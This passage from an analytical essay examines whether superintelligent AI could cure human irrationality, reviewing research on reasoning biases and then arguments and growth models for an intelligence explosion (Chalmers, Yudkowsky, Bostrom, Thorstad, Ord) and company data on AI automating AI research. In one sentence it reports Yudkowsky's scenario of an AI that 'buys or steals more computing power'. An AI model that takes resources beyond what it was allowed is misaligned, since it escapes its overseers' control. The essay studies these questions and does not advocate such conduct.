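To see how much this helped, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem, the formula behind the calculation. Each student solved every problem twice, a week apart, once with probabilities and once with counts. The researchers asked the students to write down their reasoning and, to exclude lucky guesses, counted an answer as correct only if it matched the true figure to within rounding and the student's notes showed a valid method. The students got 16% of answers right with the usual three percentages and 46% with the equivalent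 counts. A shorter version of the problems, which required less calculation, raised the scores to 28% with probabilities and 50% with counts.

Physicians also did better with diagnostic problems stated as counts, reaching the right answer 46% of the time (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1999).

This view is called ecological rationality. Its supporters judge a way of thinking by how well it works in the surroundings to which people have adapted, and they expect simple shortcuts to do well there. The view is a useful correction to the idea that people are hopeless at statistics, but it excuses fewer errors than it might seem to. When a problem is stated in counts, somebody has already multiplied the 1% by the 80% for the reader, and about half the answers were still wrong. People also now encounter percentages regularly, so those who reason badly with them will make mistakes fairly often, even if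 the same way of thinking served their ancestors well.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also found a failure that does not depend on anyone's preferred standard. In a second study, 15 students solved the same problems in three mathematically equivalent wordings, all using percentages. On average, a student's highest and lowest estimates for the same problem were about 40 percentage points apart, so at least one of them was badly wrong, whatever the right answer was.

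### Which findings have held up

Base-rate neglect is one of the more reliable findings in this field, since even its critics can reproduce it. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave students the standard percentages, the students answered correctly only 16% of the time, much as earlier research would predict. The benefit of using counts instead has also been replicated, but it seems smaller than the first results suggested. McDowell and Jacobs combined many such experiments in 2017 and found that about 24% of people solved the problems with counts, compared with 4% with probabilities.

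The conjunction fallacy has also proved reliable, and researchers have since devised dozens of problems that produce it. How often people commit it depends heavily on the wording, as Tversky and Kahneman themselves showed. They asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack. In 65% of replies, the second figure was higher. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, the error rate dropped to 25%, and to 11% among people who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Later experiments suggest that percentages can also reduce the error if the question makes the groups clear.

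Both sides broadly agree about what happens in these experiments. But Kahneman and Tversky's sweeping 1972 claim that man "is not Bayesian at all" has not lasted. It is hard to reconcile with students using Bayesian methods in half of their answers once the question is reworded.

### Shortcuts that are worth taking

Another defence of human reasoning starts from the cost of thinking. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that many biases are what one should expect from a mind that makes the best use of limited time and computing power. They call this standard resource rationality, and it makes the idea of bounded rationality more exact. Of all the shortcuts that a human brain can carry out, the best is the one with the highest value on this measure:

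value of a shortcut = expected benefit of the resulting decision − cost of the time and mental effort it takes

Suppose a shopper picks up the first acceptable bottle of washing-up liquid. Comparing all twelve brands would take her four minutes and save her 20p. If she values her time at £12 an hour, those four minutes are worth 80p, so the comparison would leave her 60p worse off. If she bought a car the same way, she would probably be making a mistake.

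Lieder and Griffiths apply this reasoning to several well-known biases. One is anchoring, in which a person's estimate stays too close to their first guess. If people start from a guess and adjust it step by step, each step takes time and improves the answer by less than the one before, so it makes sense to stop a little early. Psychologists used to take anchoring as a sign that people think too little. In one group of experiments on planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent. There is also evidence that people sometimes think too much. When researchers paid volunteers to judge quickly whether more dots on a screen were moving left or right, the volunteers gathered more evidence than was worthwhile.

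Muehlhauser, who uses a stricter standard of rationality, makes a related concession in *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*. He writes that some people he knows would gain more from working on their social skills than from studying rationality further.

This approach can be used to excuse any foolish act, because an inventive theorist can propose a mental limitation that would make the act sensible. Lieder and Griffiths recognize this problem and say that researchers should measure people's limitations independently instead of assuming whatever makes the theory fit. They also say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Their argument depends on evolution or experience having tuned people's shortcuts, which requires plenty of practice and mistakes that have consequences. But a person can hold absurd beliefs about astronomy for a lifetime without suffering any consequences.

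This limitation matters for the cure argument because many of the decisions MacAskill lists, such as how to treat digital beings or control new weapons, would be new to everyone. Nobody has had the practice that might have produced good shortcuts for making them, and mistakes could do great harm.

Even the best shortcut available to a human brain can give the wrong answer. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that psychologists should reserve the word "bias" for departures from resource rationality. By that standard, a physician who did the best she could in the time available but got the answer wrong would not be biased, though her patient would be just as badly informed as if she were. A defender of premise 1 could therefore accept most of what Lieder and Griffiths say and restate the premise as the claim that humans make serious errors that a mind with more resources would avoid. That version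 is easier to defend and does not require calling the physician irrational.

### Four causes of error

Whether a more intelligent mind would avoid an error depends on the error's cause. The errors discussed so far have at least four causes, and a single error can have more than one.

Some errors come from too little computing power. A person may know exactly how to solve a problem but be unable to do it in time. For example, a chess player who understands the rules perfectly still can't follow every line of play to the end. More intelligence could remove many of these errors, almost by definition, if it brings more speed and memory. It would not remove them all, because some problems are too large for any finite mind.

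*Missing knowledge of method.* The Salzburg students had pen and paper and about five minutes for each problem. The calculation takes two multiplications, an addition and a division, and the researchers did not penalise slips in the final division. Most of those who failed probably had the mental capacity for the calculation but did not know which one to do. Practice without teaching helped little. In the second study, students who worked through 72 versions of such problems were still getting most of them wrong at the end.

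More intelligence could in principle remove this kind of error, because a clever enough person can work out a method that nobody has taught them. One student in the second study did so by imagining all possible cases as a beam and cutting pieces from it. For the medical test, one could take a beam 1,000 millimetres long and cut 10 millimetres from the right-hand end to represent the women with cancer. One would then keep 80% of that piece, which is 8 millimetres, and 9.6% of the remaining 990 millimetres, which is about 95. Dividing the 8 millimetres by the total length of the two pieces kept gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem.

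Teaching people the method is usually easier than waiting for them to invent it. On a version of the Linda problem that asked people to rate each statement separately, 82% of undergraduates made the error, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. But people who know a rule don't always notice when to use it. When Tversky and Kahneman placed the two statements in a list of eight, doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory did almost as badly as undergraduates with no training.

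In motivated reasoning, people reason towards a conclusion because they want it to be true. The accountant with the losing shares is one example. A critical commentary printed with Lieder and Griffiths's paper gives another. Someone who believes that the moon landings were faked will notice and remember whatever supports that belief, and dismiss everything else. The commentary argues that no appeal to limited resources could show this to be rational. It also accuses the paper of the same fault, for listing the biases that fit its theory without looking carefully for those that do not.

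More intelligence alone probably would not remove motivated reasoning, since the accountant already uses hers to make excuses. She would have to want the truth more than she wants to avoid the feeling of loss. How far intelligent people show such bias in favour of their own side is a question for experiment.

*Weakness of will.* A man who has an important interview in the morning wants to do well and knows that he should go to bed, but he watches another two episodes of a television series. His beliefs are accurate and he has drawn the right conclusion from them, but he does not act on it. Lieder and Griffiths cite research that explains some such lapses by the effort that self-control takes. If resisting temptation is hard work, a sensible mind will not resist every time, and a mind with more resources might lapse less often. If the man simply finds the next episode more attractive than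 tomorrow's interview, extra intelligence would help only indirectly, for example by helping him foresee the problem and give the remote control to his wife.

Premise 1 is therefore true of all four causes, but the rest of the cure argument fits the first two much better than the others. The laboratory evidence is also strongest for errors of calculation and method, because researchers can set problems with known answers and count the mistakes. It is harder to prove that someone was dishonest with themselves.

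### Disagreements that are not errors

People can also make different choices because they want different things. Suppose two women test positive in the screening, and both understand that the probability of cancer is about 7.8%. One asks for a biopsy that week because she could not bear the uncertainty. The other would rather avoid a needle and wait for a second scan. They differ only in what matters to them, so neither has made a mistake. The same is true of people who compete for something that only one of them can have.

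This distinction matters because people are tempted to treat other people's values as biases. A machine that "corrected" one of these women so that she chose as the other did would have replaced her preferences without making her more rational.

One rough test is to show people the reasoning against their choice and see whether they change their minds. The physicians who ranked the symptoms wrongly were dismayed when they saw the rule they had broken, which suggests they had erred by their own standards. The woman who wants the biopsy would probably still want it after hearing the argument for waiting. The test is less reliable for motivated reasoning, because the accountant would hear the argument for selling and find another excuse.

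### Whether irrationality helps discovery

The online essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* suggests that human irrationality might be useful, and a complete cure therefore undesirable. It argues that intelligence is good at searching where people already know to look, but that major advances depend on "unknown unknowns", things nobody knew to look for, which people find largely by luck. A noisy, badly organized brain might have more such luck because it gets distracted and strays from the course the evidence supports. If so, a perfectly rational mind might miss discoveries that a human would make by accident.

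Some randomness may help people search for ideas, since an idea that leads to a great discovery can look worse at first than the one it replaces. In the same way, a walker in thick fog who wants to reach the highest point in the area but only takes steps uphill will stop at the top of the first small hill she comes to. If she sometimes takes a few steps in a random direction, she has a better chance of finding the mountain next to it.

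But this is an argument for randomness, which differs from irrationality. The walker has a good reason for her random steps. In a model of human reasoning that Lieder and Griffiths describe, the mind similarly proposes random changes to its current idea, then accepts or rejects each one by a rule that leads it, given enough time, to the conclusion that follows from probability theory. A machine could use the same method, and adjust the amount of randomness to suit the problem, without being bad at statistics.

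Biases are also a poor source of randomness, because they are systematic. Someone who ignores base rates makes the same kind of mistake every time, and someone who explains away unwelcome evidence is less likely to notice anything unexpected. In 1928, Alexander Fleming found that mould had contaminated one of his dishes of bacteria and that the bacteria near it were dying. The contamination was an accident, but he discovered penicillin because he took the anomaly seriously.

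The essay leaves open how much of human knowledge came from luck and how much from deliberate problem-solving. Famous accidental discoveries are weak evidence for the role of luck, because people remember the distractions that proved useful and forget the far larger number that didn't.

A better argument for irrationality is that it can help groups. If every scientist judged the evidence in the same sensible way, they might all work on the most promising theory and neglect the others. A few stubborn scientists who overrate their own ideas keep working on the alternatives, and occasionally one of those ideas turns out to be right. Curing their overconfidence might therefore make science as a whole less successful, even though each of them would be more rational. But there are other ways to get the same benefit. For example, a research institute could pay some of its staff to pursue unlikely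 ideas without anyone having to believe that the ideas were likely.

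## Would each machine design a better one?

Premise 2 of the cure argument is that once machines could improve machines, the improvement would be explosive. Good thought this was beyond question, but he did not show how large or how fast the gains would be. Later writers have tried to settle this with more careful arguments and simple models of growth.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

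The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's three sentences into a formal argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. He put AI++ at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
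2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning as long as nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others. A nuclear war would be a defeater, as would a decision by people or the machines themselves to go no further. Chalmers thought an explosion was most likely to be prevented by a lack of motivation.

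Chalmers supported step 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine that engineers could in principle copy, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. Step 2 depends on how people make the first AI, because some methods are hard to extend. He gave the example of biological reproduction, which creates human-level intelligence but would not produce geniuses if people got better at sex. A program that learns from data is more promising, since its makers can probably improve the learning procedure or run it for longer.

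The explosion happens in step 3, which rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. According to this thesis, a system that is more intelligent than another is also better at designing intelligent systems, by the same proportion. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can design one 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 such generations, the newest machine would be over a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer.

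Chalmers also described how the thesis might fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as Good said it would, but no machine is more than about 21% better than the original designer. An endless series of improvements is therefore not enough for an explosion.

His main evidence against such a slowdown was Alan Turing. He argued that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than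 Turing without being able to design a computer, so we can learn little about intelligence in general from the example. Both points seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little direct support.

Chalmers did not claim to have proved the proportionality thesis. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he answered 26 commentaries on his paper and regretted that none had concentrated on the thesis, since the prospects for an explosion may largely depend on it. He also repeated a parody of the argument by a teacher in one of his audiences. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher, and argued that since teachers also teach teachers, a superteacher could teach even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion.

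Nobody expects good teachers to set off an explosion by training ever better teachers. A teacher who is 10% better than her colleagues doesn't reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better than theirs, and human brains limit how much anyone can learn. A machine that designs other machines has an advantage over a teacher, because it can change the brain as well as the lessons. But the parody about teachers has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't establish that an explosion would follow.

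Chalmers also showed that the argument doesn't require general intelligence. It needs only one ability that machines can use to build machines with more of it, such as programming. Other abilities would then rise to the extent that they correlate with programming, or with the ability to build systems that have them. He suggested that calculation might track a measure of intelligence more closely than wisdom would. This possibility is a problem for the cure argument, because premise 2 could be true of programming while the machines' judgement improved very little.

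### The return on thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the problem as one of investment. An AI can use its intelligence to obtain faster computers or better algorithms, which give it more intelligence to invest. Yudkowsky asks how large the return would be, and illustrates the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi supervised at the University of Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later.

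Yudkowsky applies the same idea to AI and describes three possible outcomes. If *k* is well below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Chalmers's shrinking series, in which each gain is half the previous one, would be a fizzle with a *k* of 0.5. The usual argument for a fizzle is that most interesting computing problems require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. On this view, engineers might build a machine as clever as John von Neumann, but millions of copies would achieve little more than one, and human researchers would be cheaper.

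A *k* slightly above 1 would produce an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown in roughly this way for decades, at a steady exponential rate, as people reinvest what they earn and discover. As AI gradually did more of the work, growth would speed up. The economist Robin Hanson has predicted that the economy might eventually double every one to twelve months, which would be startling but would give people some time to react.

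Yudkowsky defends the remaining possibility, an explosion with *k* well above 1. He points out that *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder to produce. Humans then invented farming, science and computers, but could not use these inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself.

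The evolutionary evidence is weak. Yudkowsky himself calls this summary of it "incredibly oversimplified", and the time natural selection needed may be a poor guide to how hard the job is for an engineer. His observation about reinvestment is more persuasive. If no mind has yet been able to redesign itself, we can't predict from the growth of human economies what would happen when one did.

The nuclear pile also shows that the speed of growth depends on how long each cycle takes, as well as on the return. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile appeared late, when the products of earlier fissions broke down, and the reaction needed them to keep going. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the pile a *k* of 1.0006, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return would have been the same, but the growth would have been 1,200 times as fast because each cycle would have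 taken less time.

### Recalcitrance

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* expresses the problem as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If both stay constant, intelligence rises in a straight line. If the machine does most of the work of improving itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence, and intelligence grows exponentially as long as recalcitrance stays constant.

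Bostrom also considered a case in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a machine twice as intelligent finds each further unit half as hard to gain. Intelligence then grows hyperbolically, becoming infinite at a definite date. Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's example intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's guide to this part of the book, Bostrom thought a fast (minutes to days) or medium (months to years) takeoff was likely but did not exclude a slow one.

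The ratio is nearly true by definition, so the argument depends on the evidence that recalcitrance would be low. Bostrom suggests, for example, that engineers could run an AI on better hardware or let it read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that these things would help but sees no reason to expect superintelligence from them, since humanity already has the Library of Congress. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might be all that is missing, but Thorstad replies that this just restates the hope. The reading group's guide, *Superintelligence 6*, describes spare hardware and unread text as one-off gains, so the case for fast growth depends on a huge increase in optimization power.

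Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposed that, with better software included, a system's capacity might double every 18 months under constant effort. But Thorstad cites economists who found that each doubling of transistors took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, and he concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

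This conclusion depends on the unit used to measure progress. At one doubling every two years, transistor numbers rose about three-millionfold over that period, so the research needed for each additional transistor fell enormously, even though the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold. Thorstad is right if a doubling of transistors adds a fixed amount of intelligence, and Bostrom is nearly right if intelligence rises in proportion to the number of transistors. Games and weather forecasting provide some evidence for Thorstad's view, but neither writer can settle the matter without an agreed unit of intelligence.

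Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examined what would happen if recalcitrance rose in line with intelligence. Suppose a machine with intelligence *I* gains (2*I* + 1) ÷ (*I* + 1) units a year. The top of the fraction is the effort, which grows as the machine becomes more capable, and the bottom is the recalcitrance. The yearly gain is 1.5 units when *I* is 1 and 1.99 when *I* is 100, and it always stays below 2. The machine would keep improving indefinitely without any explosion.

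To show that recalcitrance might really behave like this, Benthall considered prediction, which he regards as part of almost every intelligent task. A machine that updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, but no calculation is better than a perfect one.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better assumptions, though it has no intelligent way to choose them except by learning from data.
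- It can gather better data, but that requires dealing with the outside world.

Benthall concludes that a machine can't get far by rewriting its own code.

The best reply is that a limit matters only when a machine is close to it. Today's machines might be very far below perfect accuracy, and Benthall does not estimate the distance. A machine could also do more than improve its own code. In Yudkowsky's explosion, the AI buys or steals more computing power at an early stage. Data may also be easy to get in some fields. A program can generate and check millions of chess games on a computer, whereas an AI testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks may have to follow patients for years. Benthall says that his argument is not decisive, and it is probably best treated as a reason to expect uneven progress, with the fastest gains where a computer can check the answers.

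### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Thorstad's own case against an explosion starts with the burden of proof. He thinks it is an extraordinary claim that growth will stay exponential or faster until machines exceed us as much as we exceed mice, and that it needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often stops. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 paper calculated that it would become infinite in 2026 if the trend continued. It is now 2026, and demographers expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

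In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) responds that hardly anyone believes growth would actually become infinite. He argues that a hyperbolic model can be useful if it describes a large part of the rise well, even though something stops the growth before the critical date. This is a fair defence of the models but does not supply the evidence Thorstad wants. Thorstad's demand is strongest against claims about minds as far above ours as ours are above those of mice, and weaker against the claim that AI research would go several times faster for a while.

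*Physical limits* are another of his reasons. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they use too much energy, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that the laws of physics must stop the process somewhere, but sees no reason to think that human brains are near that limit. It would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had just reached the maximum. Ord lists several limits that a machine might reach much earlier, and these affect how far the improvement would go more than whether it would start quickly.

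Bottlenecks are a more immediate problem. Suppose that designing a new AI takes ten months, and that machines can do nine months' worth of this work instantly. If the tenth month is spent waiting for a factory to make chips, the process becomes ten times as fast but can't get any faster. Thorstad argues that one such obstacle is enough to slow the whole loop. Yudkowsky replies that an AI, unlike a pile of uranium, will look for ways round whatever is holding it up. It might redesign its software to need fewer chips, for example. Even a process stuck at ten times its old speed would produce a decade of progress every year, which Ord considers dangerous in itself. Bottlenecks are therefore a good argument against endless acceleration, but they give little reason to expect life to go on much as before.

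Thorstad also objects that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. Thorstad adds that if intelligence had risen in line with the number of transistors on the best chips, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent between 1972 and 2022. He asks believers in an intelligence explosion to explain what kind of intelligence that could be.

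A partial reply to Thorstad's evidence is that a straight line on one scale can be an exponential curve on another. In chess, a gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves steadily in rating, while its odds rise tenfold per decade. Ord makes this point about chess and says it is unclear which description is better. The point weakens Thorstad's evidence but doesn't reverse it. If weather forecasts improve by the same number of days each decade, a farmer gains the same amount of extra warning of rain each decade, whichever scale is used.

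### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad argues that discoveries get harder to make as research proceeds, just as fish get harder to catch once the easy ones are gone from a pond. In the 1950s, American drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved for every billion dollars they spent on research, after adjusting for inflation, but by the 2000s they were getting less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that replacing the researchers with machines would not solve this problem, because the remaining discoveries would still be harder to make.

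But better AI could also put far more rods in the water. Whether this would be enough is a question that economists can express in an equation, building on work by Charles Jones in 1995. Ord gives the version for AI, which can be written:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

- *A* is the efficiency of AI, or how much useful thinking it does with a given amount of computing power.
- *dA/dt* is how fast that efficiency is rising.
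- *δ* (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- *C* is the total computing power devoted to AI research. Multiplying it by *A* gives the amount of AI labour.
- *λ* (lambda) shows how much researchers get in each other's way. If it is 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much. If it is 0.5, they do only about 1.4 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- *β* (beta) shows how quickly the pond empties. The higher it is, the faster ideas become harder to find.

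*A* appears on both sides of the equation because more efficient AI supplies more labour for improving AI. If computing power stays fixed, growth depends mostly on the exponent *p* = 1+λ−β. Growth is exponential when *p* is 1 and hyperbolic when *p* is above 1, which happens whenever λ is larger than β.

Small differences in *p* have large effects. Suppose that A starts at 1 and that dA/dt = 0.5·A^*p*, where *t* is in years. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, then *p* is 1.2 and A = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.1*t*)^5. The denominator reaches zero in year 10, so A becomes infinite. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, then *p* is 0.8 and A = (1 + 0.1*t*)^5, which is 32 in year 10.

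| Year | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 8 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 9 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns, so diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion. The outcome depends on whether they outweigh the growth in AI labour. In Thorstad's own example of computer chips, research effort rose eighteenfold while transistor numbers rose about three-millionfold. If researchers never duplicated each other's work (λ = 1), these figures imply a β of only about 0.2. If AIs had been doing the research, and their labour had grown in line with the number of transistors, *p* would have been about 1.8.

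That calculation favors an explosion because it leaves out the factories, energy and money that better chips also required, and assumes that an AI researcher can completely replace a human one. Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an explosion, not that one is impossible. An equation with uncertain exponents is not a good enough reason either.

The equation also leaves out much of what people mean by intelligence. Because *A* measures efficiency, a rise in it means more or faster AI researchers, but not necessarily wiser ones. Ord suggests that "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name. He regards the model as a lower bound, since the AIs could also spend some of their time making themselves more intelligent. Nobody yet has a good model of how they would do this, but it could be what matters most, as Vinge's example of a dog thinking at high speed for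 a thousand years suggests.

### How long each pass takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped produce the next one. In practice, somebody has to design a new system, train it and test it before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. His main result, published in August 2026, is that if the generation time has a fixed minimum, growth can be faster than exponential but can't become infinite at a finite date.

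Each pass adds a finite amount, and only a finite number of passes fit into any period, so the total is finite. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² a year. If the growth is continuous, A becomes infinite at the end of the first year. But if A increases by A² once a year, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. A grows much faster than exponentially, but it is still finite every year.

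For A to become infinite by a certain date, two conditions must both hold: A must grow beyond every limit if the passes continue forever, and the times of all the passes must add up to a finite total. If the passes take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time has no limit, so A never becomes infinite by any date, however much each pass adds. If the times shrink fast enough to have a finite total, adding just 1 to A on every pass is sufficient.

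The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles after two years of work, and that the researchers doing the work are themselves computer programs. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months and the fourth takes three months. This is the kind of shrinking series described earlier, and here it adds up to four years:

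2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4

If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips, the first four doublings still take 45 months, but the fifth takes another three. At the end of year four, when Solomonoff's computers would have become infinitely fast, these are 32 times as fast as at the start. They then double every three months. If nothing else stops them, they are 512 times as fast by the end of year five and more than 500 million times as fast by the end of year ten.

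The minimum therefore removes the infinity but leaves growth that most people would call explosive. It has a greater effect on anything that improves only slightly with each generation. Chalmers imagined machines that doubled in speed and became 10% more intelligent each generation. With no minimum, their intelligence would also become infinite in four years. With a three-month minimum, they would complete 29 generations in ten years and be about 16 times as intelligent as at the start, on whatever scale is used to measure the 10%.

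Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could reduce the generation time to zero. Some of the loops that improve AI are slow. Inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process might take decades, and finding a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes unless something else about it improved too.

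Even Kurzweil, the person most associated with the singularity, doubted that a mathematical singularity would happen. Ord found that in 2003 Kurzweil preferred an equation in which growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

### The phases of an explosion, and the problem of measuring it

If there is a minimum generation time and also a limit to how capable AI can become, an explosion might go through these phases:

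1. Human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate.
2. AI does more and more of the research, and the generation time falls. Growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. AI approaches its limit, and growth slows and levels off.

If the doubling time can't fall below three months, Solomonoff's example goes through the second of these phases in under four years and then remains in the third, because it has no upper limit. Ord considers this sequence of phases plausible but allows for other patterns. The sequence reconciles much of the disagreement between Thorstad and those he criticizes, since growth could accelerate for a while, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect, and then slow because of the bottlenecks and physical limits that Thorstad describes. They would still disagree about how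 much growth happens before the slowdown, which premise 2 needs to establish.

Recognizing the phases would be difficult, because the shape of growth depends on the measure. If one measure of intelligence rises tenfold each year, its logarithm rises by 1 each year, so the same progress is exponential on the first measure and linear on the second. Chalmers had noticed that this affects his own argument, because for any measure on which the proportionality thesis holds, there is almost certainly another on which it fails.

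Changing to a logarithmic scale does not remove a true singularity, however. When *p* is 1.2, A reaches 10^5 at 9 years, 10^10 at 9.9 years and 10^15 at 9.99 years. Its logarithm goes from 5 to 10 to 15 over the same period and also becomes infinite at 10 years.

Some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Suppose an AI sorts post and its owner records the average number of letters between mistakes. This might be 100 one year, 10,000 the next, and infinite once the AI stops making mistakes. But its accuracy would only have risen from 99% to 99.99% to 100%. Ord makes a similar point about the time horizons published by METR, a research organisation. A time horizon is an estimate of the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests,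 but the AI might still lack creativity or be slow to learn from experience.

It is also hard to identify an explosion from a short period of growth. In the table above, the three cases are within about 5% of each other after a year, and measures of AI ability are seldom that precise. Rising growth rates are not enough either. An AI's score that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on would remain finite forever, even though it might look as if it were heading for infinity. Ord therefore wants AI companies to track their generation times, and suggests that governments might require the leading ones to report them. A company should know how many months its latest model took to build, even if it can't say how intelligent the model is.

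## What AI research by AI has shown so far

AI systems now do much of the work of building new ones, which provides some evidence for testing premise 2. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see this as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as the use of ordinary tools, much like spreadsheets replacing paper. The share of the work done by AI is not enough to show which view is right, because a tool can do most of a job without starting a feedback loop.

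### The companies' own figures

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of the company's own automation. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines AL3 as the level where AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction, and AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", as the level where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

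Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic produced its figures about itself by using its own models to rate Slack messages and other internal records. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures in future.

The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. If AI did its 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, a project that used to take 100 days would take 74, which is only 1.35 times as fast. This is the bottleneck problem described earlier, which engineers call Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the time people take to review the code is now the bottleneck at Anthropic.

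OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. This claim was also based on OpenAI's own measurement.

OpenAI also published figures on how often its models finished internal research tasks with and without help. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, examined them in an essay for the blog Noahpinion. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86% of the time. The longest tasks they could finish alone 80% of the time would take a person about 15 minutes. The July results were no better than the average for the first seven months of the year.

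These figures are compatible with the claim about an intern, because an intern has a supervisor. A model that needs correcting several times during a three-day task may still save its supervisor most of the three days. Without a supervisor, errors accumulate. A project of ten short tasks, each with an 86% chance of success, has only about a 22% chance of succeeding if any one failure ruins it. A model that could notice and repair its own mistakes would do better.

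### Checks from outside

Studies of how well AI does research give mixed results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in which AI-generated research ideas rated highly compared with human ones. But in *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in coming up with good ideas and in carrying them out. Four attempts are a small sample, but the weaknesses fit OpenAI's figures, in which the models often needed help.

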